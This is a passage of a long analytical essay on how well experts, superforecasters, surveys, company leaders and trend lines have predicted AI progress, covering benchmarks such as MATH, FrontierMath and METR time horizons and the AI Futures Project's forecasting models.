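All four results were better than the forecasters expected. One low probability wouldn't be a mistake on its own, since someone who gives 10 per cent to each of ten events should expect one of them to happen. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raise all of them together. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, the probability of all four would be 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

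The experts' advantage disappeared over all 38 questions, where superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

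In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were closer on AI, where progress was fast, and further off on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field. Four results are too few to tell which.

Individual experts and skilled forecasters failed to beat mechanical rules that predicted "no change" or "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who did better than five out of six. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change" but none that they beat the trend. The participants did beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

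These comparisons pool AI with subjects that change much more slowly. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that barely moved, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on those. That forecast must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, since even people who expected improvement guessed too low. The Institute's summary doesn't give a separate AI score for the trend rule, so these results don't show whether trend extrapolation would have beaten the AI experts on AI questions.

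Averaging also helps less when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose half of each person's squared error is unique to that person and the other half is shared by everyone. The average of 100 forecasts then has a typical error only 29 per cent smaller than an individual's, and adding more people barely reduces that error. If most participants underrated language models for similar reasons, the median would have underrated them too.

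The Institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

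### Steinhardt's contest and the trend on MATH

The tournament's participants already had evidence that forecasters could underestimate progress on MATH. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on it and other benchmarks. MATH was only a few months old, and the best model scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but the record by then was 50.3 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places that result in the far tail of their predictions. Google had reached it with Minerva, a large language model that it trained further on mathematical text and allowed to write out its working. In Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasters' predictions were too low again, and those of AI experts were lower still.

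A result in the far tail means that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow and their central estimates were too low. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini has also found that people were overconfident when they forecast AI progress.

A trend line couldn't have helped in 2021, because there was only one score. By October 2022, when the tournament closed, there were two, 6.9 and 50.3 per cent. An S-curve through them, with the log-odds rising at a constant rate, passes 99 per cent in mid-2024. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question set by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed in January 2025 with the record at 94.8 per cent. The curve was several points too high, but probably closer than the forecasts of most of the tournament's participants, who considered the scores that models reached unlikely.

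Few people would have trusted that curve at the time, and with good reason. It rests on two points, and the second was a leap by one model with special training. If Minerva had used up the easy gains, the curve would have been badly wrong. (The crowd on Metaculus ended at 95 per cent, almost exactly right, but forecasters there could keep changing their answers until the question closed, when the scores were already public.)

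### Why participants expected spending to level off

The tournament also included questions about the causes of AI progress, for which the trend had a longer history. In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Hadshar compared the answers with the figures Epoch AI took from historical trends for its Direct Approach model. The model uses the cost of the largest training run, the yearly growth in that cost, and the yearly gain from better algorithms.

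| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Growth in that cost per year | 6.4 to 11% | 5.7 to 19.5% | 34 to 91% |
| Gain from algorithms per year | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Median date of transformative AI in the model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

Spending growth accounts for the largest part of the 29-year gap between the superforecasters' date and Epoch AI's. The participants' spending forecasts were also the first to prove wrong. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, nearly seven times the experts' median for 2024 and more than eleven times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters' 2024 median of $35 million grew at 11 per cent a year, the top of their range, it would reach $400 million in 2047.

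The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. Their growth rates cover the years to 2050, and growth in spending must slow before then, because a $60 million budget growing by 91 per cent a year would exceed a quadrillion dollars by 2050. Epoch AI also used research published after the tournament closed. The question about algorithms concerned only image recognition, where one team noticed that people had stopped submitting new results to the public leaderboard.

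In their written reasons, participants looked at a trend and decided that it had ended. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Others concluded from the Chinchilla result that a shortage of text would keep models small and cheap, and one team wrote that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

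The finding about Chinchilla was correct but a weak reason to expect low spending. Training on more text costs money, just as training a larger model does, and developers had not yet run out of text. Other participants followed Cotra and expected spending to keep rising until it reached the limits of company budgets, but they were too few to move the medians.

Both groups treated the existing trend in algorithmic progress as about the best that could happen. The question was based on Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in seven years, or 1.72-fold a year. The experts' range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, stopped at 1.70-fold. One participant argued that such rates "usually revert to the mean". Some trends do, but excluding the current rate from the range relies almost entirely on that argument.

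As with Cotra's model, few participants believed the dates their own forecasts produced. With the experts' inputs, the model gives a 65 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median expert put the chance at 16 per cent. The question counted transformative AI as having arrived once the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a year, and many participants may have doubted that capable AI would cause such growth.

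### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the end of 2024. It asked 421 people for the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The table uses the results that Epoch AI published with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, and adds the error that a forecast of no change would have made. (The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, announced while the survey was open.)

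| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 | 9 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 | 48 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 | 17 |

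The median forecast beat "no change" on all five. Epoch AI didn't score a trend line, and there were few earlier scores to base one on, particularly for FrontierMath, which was less than two months old when the survey began.

The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench, where they guessed 20 points too low. A few dozen of them explained their forecasts. Many said the tasks looked hard, and didn't extend the benchmark's past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking because these might attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks these two ideas are the main reasons the forecasts were too low. But people who explain their answers may not be typical, so this is only weak evidence that extending the trend would have worked better.

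Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that reasoning models suit programming, others that companies train specifically for this test. Epoch AI thought these arguments were sound and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80 per cent. The faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found soon afterwards may explain why. They may well have lowered scores by several points, which no forecaster who looked only at the models could have foreseen. But they can't have set a hard limit near 80 per cent, because Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved each of 87 per cent of the problems.

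The results also depend on who took part. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look well calibrated in any year when progress is fast. But the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest.

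Even these optimists underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting value of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the December 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they were extending growth of two to three times a year, and tripling the corrected starting value gives $19.2 billion. So perhaps a fifth of the error came from the old data, and most of it came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year.

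Cotra, who came third in the survey, had the same experience. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She had expected the opposite, since people usually say that forecasters underrate benchmark progress and overrate usefulness. For 2026 she relied more openly on trends. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median forecast was 169.

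Forecasts about society were mixed. The median respondent predicted that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Respondents gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and it did. Many had argued correctly that models would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's threshold also covered help for people with basic training.

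### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a permanent panel. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether they change their minds when the evidence changes. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that in the first three months, the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts did not differ systematically.

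LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of very hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hardest group in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent within a few weeks of these forecasts, after the survey had closed.

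The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because that group had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the post. Before GPT-5.2, each of the leading models had solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points, so solving two by luck would account for most of the gap between 14 and 33 per cent.

METR's time horizons make a better comparison, because they have a trend that the experts could have used. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would achieve 80 per cent success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public.

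When the survey opened, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is less than 1.4 doublings beyond that. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model reaches eight hours in five and a half months, towards the end of October 2026. At the slowest rate that METR has published for 80 per cent horizons, a doubling every 204 days, it takes about nine months.

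The experts' median forecasts follow the trend through the end of 2026 and then slow sharply. Their median for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which from 1.5 hours in April means a doubling about every seven months, very close to METR's long-run rate. Going from 3.4 hours to their median of eight by the end of 2030 means a doubling only every three years or so, less than a fifth as fast. These medians come from two separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed both.

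No public figure for 80 per cent success settles the matter yet. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is presumably for 50 per cent success, and 80 per cent horizons have usually been four to six times shorter. That suggests an 80 per cent horizon of seven to ten hours, so models may already have reached the eight-hour mark or come close to it, about four years before the experts' median date. However, the reported horizon comes from the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues reported on in November, and changing the tasks can lengthen measured horizons.

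The experts could still be right about work in real companies. Naam argues that horizons at 80 per cent success are growing far more slowly there. Some panellists may have been thinking of such work, although the question was about METR's benchmark.

The panel's forecasts can also be compared with a trend in AI's own forecasting ability. ForecastBench, which the Institute also runs, compares the accuracy of AI systems with the accuracy that superforecasters achieved in 2024. In late 2025 the Institute extrapolated past scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. It then asked the panel when this would happen, and the median answers were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached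 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary results for one of the two types of question.

If that result holds, the trend line's forecast was a few months too late and the best human group's was more than a year too late. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected to the benchmark earlier in the year, when its forecasters were still ahead. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions had answers, and that these were mostly short-range questions drawn from data series, where AI has built-in advantages. That limits what the benchmark shows about judgement in general, but the panel was forecasting results on the benchmark itself.

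The superforecasters have moved closer to the experts since 2022. The Institute asked 264 panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on eight-hour tasks, so their 2022 ranking is a poor guide to which group will do better next time.

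### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more AI researchers than a tournament can, but most of their questions are about dates decades away. In the large surveys associated with AI Impacts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, to 2047 in 2023. Sarma and colleagues ask whether the researchers were responding to evidence or following an old habit of putting human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If they had kept it at a constant distance, the date given in 2023 would have been seven years later than the one given in 2016. Instead it was 14 years earlier, which suggests they were responding to something, although the new date was 24 years away, within the habitual range.

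In mid-2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to write a high-school history essay, or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the researchers expected both to take years, but ChatGPT appeared within months. A trend line would have been little help, since nobody had a long series of scores for essays. But anyone who had spent an afternoon using the best language models of 2022 had direct evidence that AI was close to writing the essays, at least.

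Answers also depend on who responds and exactly what they are asked. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, found that researchers from Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. The choice of question made an even larger difference in the 2023 survey, where the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for human-level AI.

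The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its panel. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each description as the best match. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability experts gave to rapid progress. These quantities are different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected both its report and the post that had introduced the panel.

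The panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that beats 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all desk work without costing more than five times as much. This date can be misread because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered only 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which their forecast reaches in roughly 2057.

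### Evidence from politics and other technologies

Few AI forecasts have reached their target dates, but other fields have longer records. In the best-known study, Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades and found them less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites this as a reason to doubt AI experts too, but adds that technical progress is often more regular than politics. Computer hardware, solar power and gene sequencing have all improved steadily for long periods. Experts can use that regularity in their forecasts, but it also makes a trend line harder to beat.

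In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared past expert forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies with what simple models would have predicted at the time. They checked both against the actual costs in 2019. One model assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another, Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If a solar panel costs $100 and each doubling cuts the price by a fifth, three doublings bring it to about $51.

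The models did better than the experts. Both were too pessimistic about almost every technology, and Meng and colleagues suggest the reason was that government policy and growing markets had changed the whole energy sector. So a trend line can beat the experts and still miss a change in what drives the trend. The AI revenue forecasts for 2025 showed the same pattern. Tripling the correct starting value would have given a better forecast than the median respondent's, but it would still have been $11 billion too low.

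Shannon Fye and colleagues scored a wider range of technology forecasts in 2013. Of the nine features they examined, only a forecast's method and how far ahead it looked had a clear effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. In AI, too, experts have seemed weakest on dates. The tournament's experts gave more than twice the probability that superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred over the next three years, but the later panel expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks years after the trend line reached them.

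## Do people inside AI companies forecast better?

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, people who worked in the AI industry gave much the same forecasts as economists and academics. But staff at the leading companies have evidence that others lack, including unreleased models, failed training runs and orders for chips that won't arrive for months. They also have the most to gain from what investors and customers believe about AI, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust what they say.

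### How far ahead can insiders see?

Insiders' clearest advantage is that they know a finished model before the public does. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that his company had held back its first model for roughly six months (transcript, CFR, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, a six-month lead amounts to seven points. A forecaster with that lead has already seen half the change that a one-year forecast covers, but only a twentieth of the change that a ten-year forecast covers.

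A company's building plans help its staff forecast somewhat further ahead. A data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so they know roughly how much computing power the company will have over that period. Small experiments also show them which methods it is likely to use. But they don't have this information about rival companies, and one of those may hold the record on the date the forecast is for.

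Private evidence seems to matter less for the longest forecasts. Amodei recalled that in 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues measured how models improved when training cost $1,000 or $10,000, and expected the trend to continue up to $10 billion. That bold forecast has held up so far. But Gwern Branwen reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from published results, and Kokotajlo wrote his scenario for 2026 before he joined OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, which suggests that the data can't settle the question even for those who have it.

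### Forecasts before and after o3

In November 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into problems with their next models. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, "There is no wall." The following month OpenAI announced o3, which the company said solved about 24 per cent of FrontierMath. The previous best score was 2 per cent.

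The AI Digest survey ran from 30 November to 20 January, so it was open when o3 was announced. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o3 immediately passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI later compared the answers given before and after the announcement with the actual result of 40.7 per cent.

| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
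|---|---|---|
| Best reported score | 2% | 24% |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | about 11% | about 51% |
| Error | 30 points too low | 10 points too high |

(Epoch AI gives the errors as "around 30%" and "around 10%". These must be percentage points, because otherwise the earlier median would have been above o3's score.)

Learning a single result cut the typical forecast error by two-thirds. Anyone at OpenAI who knew the score in early December could have made the more accurate forecast before others could. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that she registered her forecasts on 13 December, about a week too early to use the result, which helps explain why FrontierMath was the exception to her overestimates.

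Different people answered before and after, which weakens the comparison. The later group also relied on OpenAI's own measurement. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's highest score was about 18.7 per cent. The later median was 27 points above OpenAI's figure. Adding the same 27 points to Epoch AI's figure gives about 46, so OpenAI's higher figure could account for half of the overshoot. The rest may be overreaction. Epoch AI's writer expected more than 50 per cent by the end of the year, thought 75 per cent was reasonable, and now says he made too much of o3.

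### How company leaders' forecasts turned out

The table lists forecasts with their key wording. The first two come from Amodei's March 2025 talk.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: in "three to six months", AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei on Anthropic's ASL-3 risk level: "We may actually hit that this year" | December 2025 | Met, as a precaution |
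| OpenAI, early 2025: models will "cross this threshold in the near future" for helping novices create biological threats | No date | Happened within the year |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, January 2025: AI able to work as a "midlevel engineer", probably in 2025 | December 2025 | Too vague to score |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
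| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |

Amodei's forecast about code has been checked the most closely. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined it a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The group charitably assumed that he meant only Anthropic's code, and counted the lines that staff merged into shared code bases. It estimated that AI had written about half of those lines overall, and 90 per cent on only a minority of teams. By then, Amodei had called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that it held "on many teams".

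In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, gave a figure of over 80 per cent of merged code for May, though Cherny may have been counting something else. The gap supports Redwood Research's earlier advice to trust precise claims in Anthropic's official documents over casual remarks by its staff.

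By the official figure, AI was probably still writing less than 90 per cent of Anthropic's merged code after 14 months, so Amodei was too early by a factor of about three. If he meant all software, he was much further off, since Fortune (2026) put the AI-written share at most other businesses at 20 to 40 per cent in January 2026. He was right about the direction, and a forecast of no change would have been far less accurate, because AI had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025.

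Redwood Research reads his forecast as roughly a 65 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent within six months, which leaves a 35 per cent chance of falling short, as happened. A sceptic who gave failure 80 per cent would have assigned the outcome 2.3 times as much probability. That is evidence in the sceptic's favour, but too little to change anyone's mind much.

Amodei also said that in a year AI "may" be writing practically all code. Nobody can score this forecast, because "may" fits either outcome. The word also tends to disappear when other people repeat the forecast. A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omits it, reporting that Amodei said AI would be writing all code in a year.

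Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would have been little help in predicting how much more programmers would produce. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose code was 90 per cent AI-written would produce less than twice as much as before, because AI makes it easy to write large amounts of low-value code.

The two forecasts about risk ratings did better. ASL-3 is Anthropic's level for models that could let an unskilled person do weapons work that now requires, for example, a doctorate in virology. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without having established that the model had reached that level. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It raised its risk rating later that year, which the AI Digest respondents had thought unlikely.

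In both cases, the companies had test results from models close to the threshold, which is where private evidence should help most. They also decided the ratings themselves, so these forecasts were partly statements about what they planned to do.

Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to judge, because coding agents could do some of a midlevel engineer's work by the end of 2025 and he hadn't said how much of it they would need to do. In July 2026 he said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, so he, at least, doesn't seem to think progress kept to his schedule.

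In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building a research intern, which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A human intern might need that much help too, so whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how much direction the definition allows.

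Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI will be easier to check, because the company described what it meant: systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In the same month as Anthropic's statement, its chief executive, Amodei, said with 70 to 80 per cent confidence that this would take two, three or "maybe four" years. His range starts at about the time Anthropic's ends, so powerful AI arriving in 2028 would fit his forecast but not the company's.

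Amodei later told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he wasn't sure he would have predicted the turn towards code. An error of a year or two is small for a forecast made in 2019, but it could be as long as the whole period covered by a forecast that looks two to four years ahead.

### Incentives and selection

The best-known case against relying on insiders is *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024 by three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor. Industry leaders had said for years that larger models would keep bringing large gains. Within a month of reports that this approach was in trouble, many were saying that the future lay in letting models think for longer. The essay argues that leaders who reverse themselves so quickly are not much better informed than other people, and that their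 commercial interests shape what they say. According to the essay, insiders have an incentive to make commercially useful claims "and have a track record of doing so" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Willison's post is dated 19 December, the day before OpenAI announced o3. The timing counts against the claim about information, because some people at OpenAI must already have known of a result that would transform forecasts for the following year. But Narayanan and colleagues had also written that longer thinking could bring rapid gains in the short term, especially on problems with clear right answers such as mathematics. They had worked out the direction from public evidence, though OpenAI's staff also knew the size of the jump.

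The argument about incentives still holds after o3. Altman's "There is no wall" turned out to be a fair description, but outsiders couldn't have learned much from it. Suppose a chief executive would post such a message 90 per cent of the time if progress were continuing and 80 per cent of the time if it had stalled. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of continued progress at only 53 per cent. A high score on problems the company had never seen would be much stronger evidence, because a company whose progress had stalled couldn't easily achieve one.

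Insiders can be sincere and still be a biased sample. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on the future of AI, suggested in Fortune (2025) that the gap between academics and industry leaders may reflect the attitudes people had when they chose their careers. If half of all AI researchers expected human-level AI soon, and 40 per cent of those joined a leading company compared with 10 per cent of the rest, four-fifths of the staff would expect it soon, and their agreement would mostly reflect who applied.

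### Speaking against the company's interest

One reply is that some insiders say things that should hurt their employers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) makes this case about AI companies' calls for governments to restrain them, noting that the people making these calls have both the clearest view of the technology and "the strongest incentives to keep the race going". A forecast of dangerous progress is more believable if it could lead to regulation that costs the forecaster money.

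It can be hard to tell what is against someone's interest, though. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Alex Bores, a New York legislator cited by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a leading believer in larger models, said in 2024 that their gains had levelled off. TIME noted that his new company had less money and computing power than its rivals and would benefit if size stopped mattering, so his statement may not have been the admission it appeared to be.

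Actions that require personal sacrifice are better evidence than words alone. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed his own forecasts, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since colleagues who had seen the same results stayed and disagreed with him.

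### How could outsiders check private evidence?

Redwood Research asks Anthropic to publish forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. It suggests forecasting which programming tasks AI will do unaided, or how much AI will speed up the company's engineers, instead of what share of the code AI will write. Redwood Research also worries that criticism like its own will discourage executives from making specific forecasts, and promises to praise those who do.

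AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that the basic procedure takes little effort. People register their answers in advance, and the organisers score them when the year is over. A company could do the same before each large training run. It would write down the scores it expects, with a range for each, and publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After releasing the model, it would publish the document, and outsiders would run the tests on problems the company had never seen.

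The procedure would also need a complete list of training runs. Otherwise a company could register forecasts for ten runs and reveal only the three that went well. An independent auditor could keep the list, including runs the company abandoned. Outsiders could register a trend-line forecast on the same day, so that everyone could see whether the private evidence had made the company's forecast more accurate.

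Testing whether insiders forecast better than the trend line would take some time. Even if they were no better, they would beat it on at least 14 of 20 independent questions about 6 per cent of the time by chance. Twenty benchmark scores for one model are far from independent, so a convincing test would need results from many training runs, probably at several companies.

Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share internal measures of how far AI is automating their research, because they fear helping competitors or attracting regulators. They suggest an agreement among the companies, or an arrangement through governments, so that no company has to go first. Sealed forecasts would partly address the worry about competitors, who would learn nothing from the hash and could read the forecast only once the model was on sale.

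## How can trends and technical evidence be combined in one forecast?

A forecaster can start with a trend line and correct it for what they know about its causes. For example, if a shortage of chips is about to slow the growth in computing power, they can lower the slope. A causal model does this systematically by giving each cause its own equation, so that a change in one, such as slower hiring, changes the forecast date.

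The most detailed public model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The model's history is useful to study because outsiders have closely checked an early version and the group has since explained its revisions.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then far surpasses people. Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

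The accompanying model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended the trend in METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it reached a length the forecaster considered sufficient for a superhuman coder. This version gave 45 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

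If the first doubling on that curve takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the one before, instead of 10, this would take 90 months. METR's data points were too few and too noisy to determine which percentage was right.

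In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, titotal objected that the accelerating curve had little support from theory or data, and that many other curves fitted the past equally well. Titotal also objected that the model, when run backwards, matched neither METR's earlier horizons nor any plausible history of how much AI had helped researchers, and concluded that nobody should base life decisions on it.

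The group conceded several of these points. An error in the code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research in the meantime, and correcting it moved the median date by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

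The group kept the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more weight. By the group's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10 per cent is a better guess than 5.

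The group also replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, even without putting a number on it. That is fair, but here intuition improved on the model. The more complex version gave a median of December 2028. Lifland chose 2030 as his own forecast because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

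### How the AI Futures Model works

The group rebuilt its model in December 2025. The new version's main target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the more exact test in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI must work alone, with 5 per cent of the company's computing power, and get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI.

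The calculation starts with METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon that an automated coder needs. The model then relates the horizon to effective compute, the product of physical computation and software efficiency, rather than to calendar time. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if the supply of chips or researchers does. The model also includes feedback, since AI that automates more of the coding makes software improve faster. Finally, the group runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The model's probability of an automated coder by a given date is the share of simulations that produce one by then.

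Later stages cover what happens once coding is automated. They depend on how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo trusts these stages less than the first.

With Lifland's estimates, the new model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the old model did. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. Revised estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about one year. The group says improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did.

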